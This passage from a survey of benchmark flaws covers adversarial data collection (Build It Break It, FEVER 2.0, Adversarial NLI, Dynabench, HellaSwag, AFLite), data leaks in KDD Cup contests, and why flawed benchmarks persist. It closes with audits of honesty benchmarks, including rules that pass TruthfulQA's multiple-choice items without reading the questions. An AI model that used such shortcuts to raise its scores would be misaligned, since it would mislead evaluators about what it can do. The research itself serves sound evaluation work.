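A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong. For example, a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative should manage "I love this movie!" but might stumble over the word "mad" in "I'm mad for this movie!" Because the sentences differ so little, the failure points to its own cause. The organizers gave breakers more credit for breaking good systems:

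breaker's score = average over systems of (accuracy on ordinary data × share of pairs that broke the system)

Four teams attacked six systems that classified film reviews. The two teams that used a wide range of linguistic changes scored 31.2 and 28.7, and a team that generated its changes mostly by computer scored 19.3. One of the best attacks replaced "a little too willing" with "just willing enough", which turned a complaint into mild praise and fooled all six systems. Most successful pairs of original and altered text fooled several systems at once, so the teams had found weaknesses that the systems shared.

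But the share of broken pairs is a poor measure of a system's strength, because a system that gets both sentences wrong doesn't count as broken. The system with the worst average F1 score on the breakers' sentences (0.46 out of 1) broke on 26.0% of pairs, and the one with the best (0.53) broke on 25.4%.

The organizers relied on the breakers' own labels, later found some of them questionable, and recommended an outside check in future contests. They also had trouble attracting teams, and a second task, on working out who did what in a sentence, drew no outside builders. They suspected that some people didn't want to submit work for others to break, and suggested anonymous entries.

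### FEVER 2.0

FEVER is a fact-checking contest in which a system receives a claim, looks for evidence in Wikipedia, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues) reports that the first edition drew 23 teams. The same organizers added breakers and fixers for the second edition. According to *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019), breakers faced eight systems: three new ones, the four best from the first edition, and a baseline. Breakers could try out 50 items twice a day before submitting up to 1,000, divided equally among the three labels. Fixers received half of the submitted items, and the organizers kept the other half for testing.

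Let f be a system's FEVER score on one breaker's items, which requires both the right label and, where relevant, the right evidence. Let c be the share of that breaker's items that are grammatical, correctly labeled and within the rules. The organizers checked this by hand. Then

potency of an attack = c × average over systems of (1 − f)

resilience of a system = sum of (c × f) over attacks / sum of c over attacks

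The organizers' earlier plan, in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019), left rejected items out of the score. Under the final rule, bad items lowered the breaker's score, because potency was multiplied by c, the share of items judged correct. Two teams' attacks were about equally hard, since potency and c imply average FEVER scores of 21% and 20%. But the organizers judged 85% of one team's items correct and only 65% of the other's, so their potencies were 66.8% and 51.5%.

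All the systems did worse under attack. The system that did best on the ordinary test fell from a FEVER score of 68.5% to a resilience of 35.8%. The most resilient system, at 37.3%, had come seventh of eight on the ordinary test. But the top three were within 1.5 points of each other on resilience, so their order means little. On one set of paraphrased claims, systems chose the right label 43% of the time but never found the right evidence, so they failed mostly at searching Wikipedia.

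Only one team submitted a fixed system. The system's resilience rose from 32.9% to 36.6%, and its ordinary score by 1.7 points. The team was also a breaker and designed its fixes around its own attacks, so this is weak evidence that breaking and fixing makes systems robust to attacks in general.

### A leak the attackers did not target

FEVER had a shortcut much like the one in SNLI. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained BERT on the claims alone. It chose the right label 61.7% of the time, where guessing gives 33.3%, and was only about eight points behind the leading system that used evidence. Crowd workers had often written false claims by adding a negation. In the training data, 83% of the uses of "did not" and 90% of the uses of "yet to" were in refuted claims. The shortcut is even stronger when the "not enough information" items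 are removed. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa then scored 79.1% from the claims alone and 92.2% with the evidence.

None of the main attack types in FEVER 2.0 targeted this leak. Breakers earned points for any error, and claims that required arithmetic or facts from several articles produced many errors.

Schuster and colleagues instead built a test set on which no claim-only rule can work. For each claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and second evidence stating a contrary fact, then combined them in all four ways:

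| | Evidence: Tim Roth is English | Evidence: Tim Roth is American |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Tim Roth is English | Supported | Refuted |
| Claim: Tim Roth is American | Refuted | Supported |

Every claim appears once with each label, so a model given only the claims scores exactly 50%. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary two-label items to 58.3% on the new ones, and the leading FEVER system's fell from 81.8% to 58.7%.

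Giveaway phrases may not explain the whole drop. Much of the new evidence is false in reality, so a model that has memorized Tim Roth's nationality may rely on that instead of the text. It would then also be failing to check the claim against the evidence, but because of a different shortcut. Changes in training helped somewhat, and the best method compared in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reached 66.3%.

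### Adversarial NLI

The FEVER contest ended after one round of attacks. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, ran three, each against a stronger model:

1. A crowd worker received a passage and a label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label.
2. The model predicted the label, and the worker saw its probabilities. If it was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.
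3. When the model was wrong, two other people checked the item, with a third to break ties.
4. The researchers built the development and test sets only from confirmed errors. The training set also included the failed attempts.
5. They trained a new model on all the data so far and started the next round with new passages.

From the second round on, workers faced several versions of RoBERTa, chosen at random, so that they couldn't exploit a single model's weaknesses. The last two columns show RoBERTa's accuracy (guessing gives 33%) after training on all three rounds plus SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, first with both texts and then with only the hypothesis.

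| Round | Target | Attempts that were confirmed errors (%) | Average tries | Target's test accuracy (%) | Final RoBERTa (%) | Final RoBERTa, hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3 | 3.4 | 0 | 73.8 | 49.7 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 8.1 | 6.4 | 19.3 | 48.9 | 46.3 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with more data | 8.6 | 6.4 | 20.4 | 44.4 | 42.8 |

BERT was bound to score zero on the first test set, because that set consists of its errors. The falling error rate is better evidence of progress, since workers needed more tries and more time to fool the later models.

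Nie and colleagues describe the hypothesis-only scores as poor. The scores are well below the 71% that the same model reached on SNLI, but in the second and third rounds they are still 9 to 13 points above chance, and seeing the passage added less than three points. Nie and colleagues conclude that the items are too hard for current models to use the passage well. If so, most of the models' success on those rounds could have come from the kind of cue the project set out to remove.

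Some of the test items came from people who wrote only for the test set, to check whether models had learned the habits of particular writers. The final RoBERTa model scored 49.7% on these items and 53.7% overall, a gap that Nie and colleagues consider negligible. Adding the new data to training raised RoBERTa's score on a numerical stress test from 62% to 81%, but its score on the hard part of SNLI stayed at about 85%.

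### Dynabench

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this procedure into a public website where people try to fool current models and other people check the results. It started with four tasks. Confirmed model errors made up 33% of items for language inference, 34% for question answering, 35% for judging whether a text is positive or negative, and 44% for hate speech. These rates are not comparable because the models and interfaces differed.

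The hate speech project hired trained analysts instead of crowd workers. In the rounds after the first, the analysts also made a small edit to about half the entries that reversed the label. The model improved over four rounds and scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, so in this case the gains carried over to items that nobody had written to fool it.

Examples written to fool a model cost more than ordinary ones because many attempts fail and people have to check the successes. Kiela and colleagues put the price of a checked example at about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and $1.00 for Adversarial NLI. They argue that a harder benchmark may last longer and so be cheaper overall. *Dynatask* (2022) later made it easier for others to set up tasks on the site.

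### SWAG and HellaSwag

A program can also do the attacking. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, wanted multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video, without the artifacts people leave when they write wrong answers. The right ending came from the video's real captions, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. They chose among these by a procedure they called adversarial filtering:

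1. The language model writes 1,023 endings for each caption, and the program starts with a small group of them.
2. The program splits the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trains classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the test part, it finds generated endings that the classifiers rate below the real one, and replaces two per question with endings they find more convincing.
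4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with new random splits until the classifiers stop getting worse.
5. People check the result and remove gibberish and any generated ending that seems best.

The classifiers used only stylistic features, such as length, common words and short phrases. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. The finished data set had 113,000 questions. People answered 88% of them correctly, and the best model answered under 60% correctly.

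BERT came out about two months later and scored 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated why by removing the captions. BERT still scored 74.8% from the endings alone, and 60.4% when the words in each ending were also shuffled, because it had learned to recognize machine-written text.

A stronger filter could not have fixed SWAG, because filtering can only choose among the endings it is given, and nearly all of these were recognizable as machine-written. When Zellers and colleagues reran the filtering with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy on the old language model's endings never fell below about 75%. With endings from GPT, a better language model, its accuracy fell below 30%.

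They therefore built HellaSwag with GPT as the writer and BERT as the filter, using video captions and how-to articles. After filtering, BERT scored 25.5% on the video questions, but people scored only 60%, because many of the "wrong" endings made sense. Several rounds of human checks raised the human score to 94%. Longer endings, as in the how-to articles, gave GPT more chances to write something a person would reject. On the final 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%.

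HellaSwag became a standard test of common sense for language models, but Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, argue that it doesn't measure common sense well. They found ungrammatical text, many typos, and questions with more than one equally good answer. When they removed the context or replaced it with Latin filler text, more than 65% of the models' predictions stayed the same. Unrelated choices among four options would agree only about 25% of the time, so models seem to base many of their choices on the endings alone. An unchanged prediction can still be wrong, so this doesn't mean that models could score 65% without the context. Chizhov and colleagues released a corrected subset, GoldenSwag, and advise against using the full set as it is.

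### AFLite

SWAG's filter replaces wrong answers, which works only if a program can write new ones. AFLite deletes whole items instead. Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced it in *WinoGrande* (2019), a data set of sentences in which a model has to work out which of two people or things a blank refers to. Many of the sentences come in pairs that differ in a word or two and have opposite answers. The algorithm has these steps:

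1. Train RoBERTa on a small part of the data and set that part aside. Use the trained model to turn every other item into a list of numbers.
2. Pick 10,000 items at random, train a simple linear classifier on their numbers, and have it predict the answers to the rest. Do this 64 times.
3. Give each item a score, the share of these predictions that were right when the item was not in the training sample.
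4. Delete the 500 items with the highest scores, as long as they score at least 0.75.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when fewer than 500 items reach 0.75 or only 10,000 items are left.

For example, with 40,000 items, each is left out of the training sample in about 48 of the 64 runs, and AFLite can delete it if the classifier predicts it correctly in at least 36 of those runs. The procedure takes little compute because RoBERTa processes each item only once and the classifiers are simple. Pruning VSI-Bench by bias score works in much the same way.

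AFLite kept about 12,000 of WinoGrande's roughly 44,000 items. People scored 94% on the benchmark, and the best model at the time scored 79%. But AFLite can delete sound items along with flawed ones. It removes items that a classifier can easily answer from RoBERTa's representation of the sentence, whether the classifier is relying on a giveaway word or on a correct understanding of who did what. It also judges items one at a time, so it can delete one sentence of a pair and keep the other, which undoes the balance the pair provided.

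### VQA-CP and changed answer frequencies

Other adversarial splits keep all the items and only rearrange them. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2018), Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP from the existing visual questions. They grouped the questions by their opening words and answer, then distributed the groups unevenly so that the most common answer to each kind of question differed between training and test. For example, most "Is there a" questions might have the answer "no" in training and "yes" in the test. On the version made from VQA 2, accuracy fell from 43% to 16% for a question-only model and from 60% to 36% for MCB, which also uses the image.

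The paired images of VQA 2 leave a question-only rule with little to gain, but VQA-CP shifts the answer frequencies between training and test in a known direction, and researchers took advantage of this. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) found that most published methods for VQA-CP relied on knowing how the split was constructed. Many in effect inverted the training frequencies, favoring answers that had been rare, which can gain points without using the image any better. The paper also showed that very simple methods, including one that produced answers at random, beat the best published results on some types of question.

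They also found that researchers had used the test set to choose between versions of their models. To show that a method still worked on ordinary data, researchers retrained it on the ordinary split, so nobody saw how one trained model did on both splits. A method that reverses the training frequencies would fail if the same trained model were tested on both.

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, nevertheless recommend a more general version of this design. They argue that filtering never removes every cue and only makes the remaining ones harder to study, so they train on the items that follow the cues and test on those that don't. In one version, a hypothesis-only model sorts the items into easy and hard. On the hard items of MultiNLI, RoBERTa scored 79.7% after ordinary training and 68.2% after training only on the easy items. Training on a random set of the same size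 did not change the score. On Adversarial NLI, training only on the easy items lowered accuracy from 34.9% to 16.0%, which is more evidence that its hypotheses still contain cues. Teney and colleagues' warning applies here too, since a method could raise its score by avoiding whatever answer the hypothesis suggests.

### The case against selecting a model's errors

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) accept that ordinary benchmarks are broken but reject adversarial selection as the remedy. They argue that choosing items today's models get wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark.

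First, such a test rewards models for differing from the model used to select its items, rather than for being better. Suppose models A and B each get 90% of 1,000 items right, and their errors are unrelated. If we keep only the 100 items that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B about 90%, though they are equally good. Adversarial NLI has a milder version of this problem. After training on data that included the first round, RoBERTa scored 19.3% on the second round and BERT scored 32.6%, which is no better than guessing, although RoBERTa was better on both SNLI and MultiNLI. Even when the training data included all three rounds, another model, XLNet, beat RoBERTa on rounds two and three but lost to it on MultiNLI.

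Second, selection removes whatever the target model already does well. A reading test should include questions about dates even if one model handles them easily, because the next model may not. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) predicts that workers will converge on the kinds of reasoning that are hardest for the model they are trying to fool. Nie and colleagues found numerical reasoning in 38% of first-round items but in fewer than a fifth of third-round items, after the models had trained on many such examples.

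Selecting items that a model gets wrong also selects mislabeled items, because the model's correct answers to them are marked wrong. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) used programs to alter existing test sentences and then had people check them. The checks removed 86% of the altered film-review sentences.

Kiela and colleagues concede part of this, calling unnatural data "a real risk" and admitting that no one can account for models that don't exist yet. They suggest using several different models as targets, keeping old rounds in the test, and reporting scores on ordinary data as well. They also argue that the worst case matters more than the average for systems in critical uses. Their site adopted the last two suggestions for language inference. *Dynaboard* (2021) lists SNLI, MultiNLI and all three rounds of Adversarial NLI as its scoring data for that task.

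The results from HellaSwag offer them some support. BERT was the filter, yet it still beat every other model in the comparison. Another model that scored 59% on SWAG scored only 33% on HellaSwag, so the questions were hard for more than the model used to filter them. But HellaSwag's filter retrained BERT on each new split, whereas Adversarial NLI kept examples that already-trained models got wrong, so HellaSwag's results don't show the same for Adversarial NLI.

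Cost is the strongest reason not to rely on ordinary sampling alone. Bowman and Dahl note that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many test items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They estimate that 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. They would still rather pay for larger and better-checked tests than fill small ones with examples that systems get wrong. They also see a place for adversarial *competitions*, which compare several systems by how hard it is to find valid examples that each one gets wrong. FEVER 2.0 came close to this because it ran every attack against all eight systems.

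### A randomized comparison

Most studies of adversarial data compare data sets that also differ in their texts, writers and instructions. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) controlled for this by randomly assigning crowd workers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool a similar model, ELECTRA, or ordinary questions. All three groups saw the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and received the same base pay, $0.75 for five questions. Attackers earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

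From the passages with at least one successful attack on BERT, the researchers made three training sets of equal size. One had only successful attacks, one had a random sample of the attackers' questions, and one had ordinary questions. The table gives the average percentage of RoBERTa's answers that exactly matched the right one on three older adversarial tests and on 12 other question-answering data sets. For the lower rows, the researchers added each set to the 23,100 questions they started with.

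| Training questions | Adversarial tests | Other data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Random sample from attackers | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary questions | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Starting set alone | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Starting set + successful attacks | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| Starting set + random sample | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Starting set + ordinary questions | 28.7 | 47.7 |

Training on attacks helps a model answer other attacks, but not questions in general. Adding only the successful attacks to the starting set made RoBERTa worse on the other data sets than adding nothing. Adding the random sample, which includes failed attacks, worked almost as well on those data sets as adding ordinary questions, and it kept the full benefit on adversarial tests. Most of the damage therefore came from discarding the failed attacks, not from asking people to attack. The main exception among the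 12 data sets was DROP, which was itself collected adversarially and where attackers' questions helped.

These results concern training data, whereas Bowman and Dahl criticize tests. But the study also recorded the kinds of questions written, which bears directly on their second objection. In samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the attackers' questions and 50 of the successful attacks. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers learned to avoid them, and keeping only successful attacks removed most of the remaining date questions. A test made of successful attacks would hardly measure skill with dates.

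Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers an existing question to edit, as Build It Break It did with sentences, instead of asking them to write one from scratch. Dynabench's project on positive and negative reviews tried both approaches. Workers who edited a real review to fool the model produced more varied language than those who wrote their own.

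## Who caught the flaws, and what organizers did next

In eight well-known cases, the organizers usually weren't the first to find the flaw, though organizers are in the best position to find one. The table shows the number of years from the release of the data to the first published reports. "Outsiders" are people who neither organized the contest nor are known to have entered it.

| Benchmark | Who found the flaw | Method | Years to report | Repair | What the repair left |
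|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | Several groups, one of which included a creator of both data sets | Hid the premise | 3 and 1 | Hard subsets of the test data | Cues in the training data |
| Story Cloze | The winning team, and outsiders | Hid the story | 1 | Organizers and others collected new data | 69.1% accuracy from the endings alone |
| VQA | Organizers, with others | Hid the image | 0 to 1 | Organizers and others added a second image for most questions | 43.0% accuracy from the questions alone |
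| ASVspoof 2017 | Outsiders at three institutions | Not stated in the organizers' paper | About 1 | Organizers corrected the recordings | Cues in the audio around the speech |
| ASVspoof 2019 | A participating team (replay) and outsiders (synthetic speech) | Compared the two ends of recordings; measured silence | 0 and 2 | Organizers trimmed the 2024 test recordings | Uneven silence in the 2024 training data |
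| SemEval argument task | A participating team | Hid the claim and the reason; mirrored the items | 1 to 2 | The finders' mirrored test set | Cues that combine claim and warrant |
| FEVER | Outsiders | Hid the evidence | 1 | The finders' balanced test set | Facts a model may have memorized |
| ImageNet | Outsiders | Set shape against texture | 9 | The finders' stylized training images | Unchanged test photographs |

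### How often an organizer was first

Only VQA's organizers were clearly the first to report their benchmark's flaws. Their 2015 paper included a baseline without the images, and Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2016 study by three of the data set's creators on how models exploit biases in the data. For SNLI and MultiNLI, a creator co-wrote one of several independent reports. In the other six rows, the first report came from participants or outsiders.

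Organizers did more of the repair work. They helped rebuild Story Cloze and VQA, corrected the 2017 speech data, and changed a later speech contest in response to the flaw in the 2019 data. For the argument task and FEVER, the people who found the flaw also made the new test set.

The first reports of flaws came within two years for every benchmark except SNLI and ImageNet. The first report for ImageNet took nine years, even though ImageNet had a yearly contest for most of that time, probably because a convincing test needed new image-editing methods.

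### Flaws that never enter the record

These counts probably understate how many flaws organizers caught. An organizer who notices a cue while building a data set can remove it before release, and the public may never hear of it. The table therefore covers only flaws that organizers missed or left in. It also omits participants who noticed a cue, used it and kept quiet.

Even people who look for leaks can't be sure of finding them all. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, describe two contests they won partly by exploiting leaks and say they are "by no means certain" that they found every leak in either.

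No one has counted the audits that found nothing. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 practices that can distort results, including failing to report negative findings. It gives examples but doesn't estimate how common each practice is. The study of ten language inference data sets is a useful exception because it also reported its negative findings, the four data sets on which the hypothesis-only baseline gained nothing.

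The eight cases are also famous, and famous benchmarks attract more checking. They are not fully independent either. Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith worked on both the winning Story Cloze system and the SNLI study with Gururangan, and Bhusan Chettri helped to report flaws in two editions of ASVspoof. Organizers clearly found the flaws themselves in one of the eight cases, which is enough to show that they don't always do so, but this sample is weak evidence of how often they do.

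### What raised suspicion

Rosset and colleagues recommend looking for leaks by exploring the data with few preconceptions, questioning results that are much better or worse than expected, and trying the model early in conditions close to real use.

Müller and colleagues noticed the silence around synthetic speech while exploring the data, then built a detector to measure it. Surprising results led to two other discoveries. BERT nearly matched untrained people on the argument task after training on very few examples, and a speech network did much better with the end of a recording than with the beginning. None of the first reports in the table came from a system failing in real use.

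Researchers also learned where to look from earlier discoveries. Gururangan and colleagues cite flaws that others had found in visual questions, story endings, reading comprehension and lexical inference. They also cite a 2014 study showing that negation and word overlap predicted the labels in SICK, an older inference data set. SNLI came out a year later, so its creators could have run a baseline without the premise before releasing it.

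### Patient numbers in the KDD Cup

The KDD Cup is a long-running data mining contest. Siemens Medical Solutions organized the 2008 edition, which was about finding breast cancer in X-ray images. In *Breast Cancer Identification*, Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) explain how their team from IBM and Tel Aviv University won both tasks with the help of information leaked through the patients' identification numbers.

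The training data covered 1,712 patients, of whom 118 had cancer. Siemens software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots, 623 of them malignant, and described each with 117 numerical features that the organizers did not explain. In the first task, teams ranked the spots by how likely they were to be cancer. In the second, they listed as many healthy patients as they could, and a single patient with cancer on the list disqualified the entry.

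The patient numbers should have been arbitrary labels, but when the team compared them with the diagnoses, they fell into distinct groups:

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The same pattern held in the test data, so an ordinary split into training and test sets did not reveal the flaw. The team gave its model information on which of the four groups each patient belonged to.

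The first task was scored by the area under a curve showing the share of cancer patients found at each rate of false alarms, between 0.2 and 0.3 false alarms per image. Dividing that area by the width of the range, 0.1, gives the average share of cancer patients found. On data the team had set aside, adding the groups raised this share from 83.4% to 88.2%. In the contest, the team scored 93.3% and the runner-up 89.0%. The gain from the leak was about as large as the winning margin, but other steps also helped, including reordering the ranked spots, which added 3 points.

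The leak mattered far more in the second task. When models ranked the training patients from healthiest to sickest without using the patient numbers, the first patient with cancer typically appeared within the first 200. With the numbers, the first one appeared around position 1,100. The team submitted 1,020 patients and credits the leak for its huge lead over the next entry.

The winners guessed that the groups came from different hospitals. The organizers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases.

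Deleting the patient numbers would not have fixed this, because the 117 features also contained traces of where the images came from. When the team took only the harmless spots and tried to predict a patient's group from those features, the AUC was 0.865 for the group with the lowest numbers and 0.75 for the group with the highest. A model could therefore use the features to estimate how common cancer was in a patient's group.

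Perlich and colleagues conclude that every team probably benefited without knowing it, and that all the reported scores were too high. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second, because it shows the cue was available but doesn't measure how much any model used it. Some of the difference between groups could also be medical. More of the harmless spots in the lowest group came from patients with cancer elsewhere in the images, and these spots may look different from those of healthy patients.

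### A repair that created a leak

The same team won another 2008 contest, run by the operations research society INFORMS, on identifying hospital records of patients with pneumonia. To hide the answer, the organizers deleted every pneumonia code from the records and left the other diagnoses in place. This left patients whose only condition was pneumonia with no diagnosis codes, so a test record with a marker for a medical condition but no diagnosis codes was certain to be a pneumonia case.

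Rosset and colleagues estimate that this leak alone gave an AUC of 0.84, above the second-placed team's 0.83. Their own entry scored 0.88. Their software also reached 0.88 without explicit information about the leak, probably because it automatically built features that captured it. Other contestants could have used the leak in the same way without noticing.

In one experiment, a simple model that treated the number of diagnoses as a quantity had an AUC of 0.80. When it treated each number as a separate category, the AUC rose to 0.88, because the model could single out records with zero diagnoses. Such a large gain from a small technical change should make organizers look for a leak. The case also confirms the concern raised with SNLI that deleting data can create a new cue.

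### Keeping the answer out of the input

Rosset and colleagues proposed a rule based on time. When a model predicts an outcome that becomes known later, its inputs may include only what people knew at the time of the prediction, and no later event, including the outcome itself, may change those inputs. For example, a model that predicts illness should not use the sick days that the illness caused.

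The rule is hard to follow when people keep updating the data. An IBM project tried to predict which companies would buy its products, using information up to the end of 2006. The team later added text from the companies' websites, but had only the current versions. Some sites mentioned Websphere, an IBM product, probably because those companies had already bought it. The team deleted the obvious words by hand, but subtler traces could have remained.

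*Leakage in data mining* (2012) extends this approach to a wider range of problems. It defines leakage as information about the answer that a model should not have, so organizers first have to state what the model is for. It then recommends a way of managing the data, followed by a "learn-predict separation", which keeps a model from learning from information it may not use when making a prediction. The paper also covers data whose examples are not independent, and suggests ways to detect leaks for people who had no control over data collection.

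The time rule would have flagged several of the language benchmarks before anyone trained a classifier. SNLI's workers knew which label they needed and wrote a hypothesis to fit it, so the answer shaped the input. Workers wrote the wrong endings in Story Cloze the same way. In the inference data sets where people only judged existing sentence pairs, the answer came after the input, and the hypothesis-only model gained little or nothing.

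The rule is less useful for fake speech, because a synthesizer produces a recording differently from a person, and organizers still have to decide which differences are fair evidence.

### What made repair more likely

When another edition of a benchmark is planned, its organizers have a deadline for repairing flaws and an audience for the repair. The second version of the VQA data set and contest included the paired images, and the ASVspoof organizers could trim their next test set. ImageNet's last contest ended before the texture study appeared, so there was no later contest in which to make a repair.

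Another edition of a contest is not enough by itself to fix its flaws, and new data can introduce new mistakes. The FEVER organizers held a second contest in 2019, but the report on FEVER's claim-only shortcut appeared that same year, and none of the main attacks in the contest targeted that shortcut. The KDD Cup had leaks in 2000 and 2007 as well as 2008. In 2000, the organizers left internal testing patterns in the data, and in 2007, the way they prepared one task revealed information about another.

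People who found flaws have also worked with benchmark organizers. One of SNLI's creators helped expose its flaws and later tested new ways to collect such data, and Müller joined the work on ASVspoof 5. But the ASVspoof organizers had already tested the effect of silence in 2021, so he may not be the reason they trimmed the silence.

Crediting people who report flaws takes organizers almost no effort and may encourage more reports. Delgado and colleagues thanked Chettri and others by name. Chettri later reported the silence in the 2019 data, though he might have done so without the thanks.

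The correction also led to a new paper from the 2017 organizers, which presented an improved baseline with an error rate 48% lower than the original's. The paper also described 61 replay setups, drawn from 26 places, 26 playback devices and 25 recording devices. These details let the organizers compare the setups in the test set, where a speaker verification system's error rate ranged from 2% to 48% depending on the setup, a difference that one overall figure would not show.

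Such details are safer to release after a contest, when nobody can use them to improve a ranking. The KDD Cup organizers gave teams the patient numbers during the contest, and those numbers were the leak. Organizers can audit such fields before release, keep them out of the contest files, and publish them once the results are final.

### Whether users switched

There is little evidence on whether researchers adopt repaired versions, and the studies described here do not compare citations or downloads of a repaired version with those of its original. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) reports that data sets made to fix a benchmark's limits often become supplements to it, while the community keeps using the original as its standard. This finding is based on earlier studies of benchmark culture, including one researcher's observation of a team building a new image data set.

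Two earlier examples fit that pattern: ArgBench's use of the original argument data, and the user who could not find Story Cloze 1.5.

Wrong labels have not stopped people from using benchmarks either. Leech and colleagues report errors in more than 9% of MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge, and in 57% of its virology questions. They consider it a questionable practice to keep using a benchmark long after its flaws are well known.

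*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records the benchmarks that 11 AI developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. MMLU was still among the 15 most popular, and so was MMLU-Pro, a harder revision that had not replaced it.

VQA is the best counterexample, since later work such as VQA-CP built on the repaired version. Contest organizers can make every team switch by changing the data they score entries on, while maintainers of a dataset without a contest can only recommend the new version.

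Citation counts can't reliably show how many researchers switched to a repaired benchmark, because some may use the repaired version but cite only the original paper, and others may cite the repair without running it. A better study would sample papers published after each repair and record which version their experiments used.

### Why flawed benchmarks last

People have a good reason to keep a shared test even when they know it is imperfect, because it lets them compare methods on the same data. Orr and Kang trace this practice back to the early 1960s, when two researchers at Bell Labs asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits. They put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards to compare programs for reading handwriting. One published method had a reported accuracy of 78.4%, but it recognized only 19.6% of the characters on the cards.

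Other laboratories soon asked for copies of the collection. One of the two researchers, Highleyman, warned that it was incomplete and should serve only as a temporary standard, but it became the field's usual benchmark anyway. Researchers had little reason to stop using it, because even a poor common test could expose exaggerated claims that went unnoticed when each group used its own test.

Switching to a new version also makes scores impossible to compare with years of old results, and building a new data set takes money and time. Many users also have little contact with the people who know the data's limits. Orr and Kang cite Koch and colleagues, who found that more than 70% of the benchmarks in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. Borrowing can spread existing flaws and also create new ones, as it did with the zeros in the 2017 speech recordings.

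Career incentives also give researchers little reason to move to a version of a benchmark on which everyone's scores are lower. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes an argument by Koch and Peterson that when prestigious publications require a record score, the safest choice is to make small improvements to proven methods. Leech and colleagues add that researchers usually have to evaluate their own methods, and that the publication system makes it hard to publish negative results. An audit that finds nothing is much harder to publish than one that finds a dramatic flaw in a famous benchmark, which helps to explain the missing counts.

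Companies have a further reason to choose benchmarks on which their models score well. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use the benchmarks in their announcements mainly to position their products in the market. Of the 231 benchmarks they recorded, 63.2% appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 38.5% in only one announcement. The study leaves out technical reports and model cards, so other developers may have used some of these benchmarks without advertising the scores. Even so, rivals who don't report a score on a benchmark have less reason to check it for shortcuts.

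Baack and colleagues found that developers credited the same benchmark with different skills, depending on the story they wanted to tell about a model. This makes flaws harder to establish, because whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the skill the benchmark is supposed to test.

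## Audits of honesty and safety benchmarks

Researchers have run similar audits on benchmarks that test whether AI systems tell the truth, recognize danger and detect attacks. Many of these benchmarks also contain cues that predict the right label. There is less evidence that models use the cues, and in one case good evidence that they mostly don't.

### TruthfulQA and the odd one out

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) became the standard test of truthfulness in language models. Models learn from text written by people, so they can repeat popular misconceptions. Lin and colleagues call these errors imitative falsehoods. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

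TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and superstitions. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that they thought some people would get wrong, tried them on GPT-3, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 of the same kind without testing them. In the main task, the model writes its own answer and a person judges whether it is true. The best model in 2021 was truthful on 58% of the questions, and a person with internet access was truthful on 94%.

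The benchmark also has a multiple-choice version. Lin and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the other options. Other researchers later began to put all the options in the prompt and ask for the right one, which let a model compare them. Many of the false options were paraphrases of each other, because Lin and colleagues had written them partly to help grade free-form answers.

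TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed in January 2025 how much a model could gain from such comparisons. TurnTrout is the pen name of the AI researcher Alex Turner, who worked on this with Mark Kurzeja. Turner studied 256 questions with exactly one right option and found two rules that work without the question:

- Reject any option that, if true, would make another option true as well.
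- Choose the option that differs most from the others.

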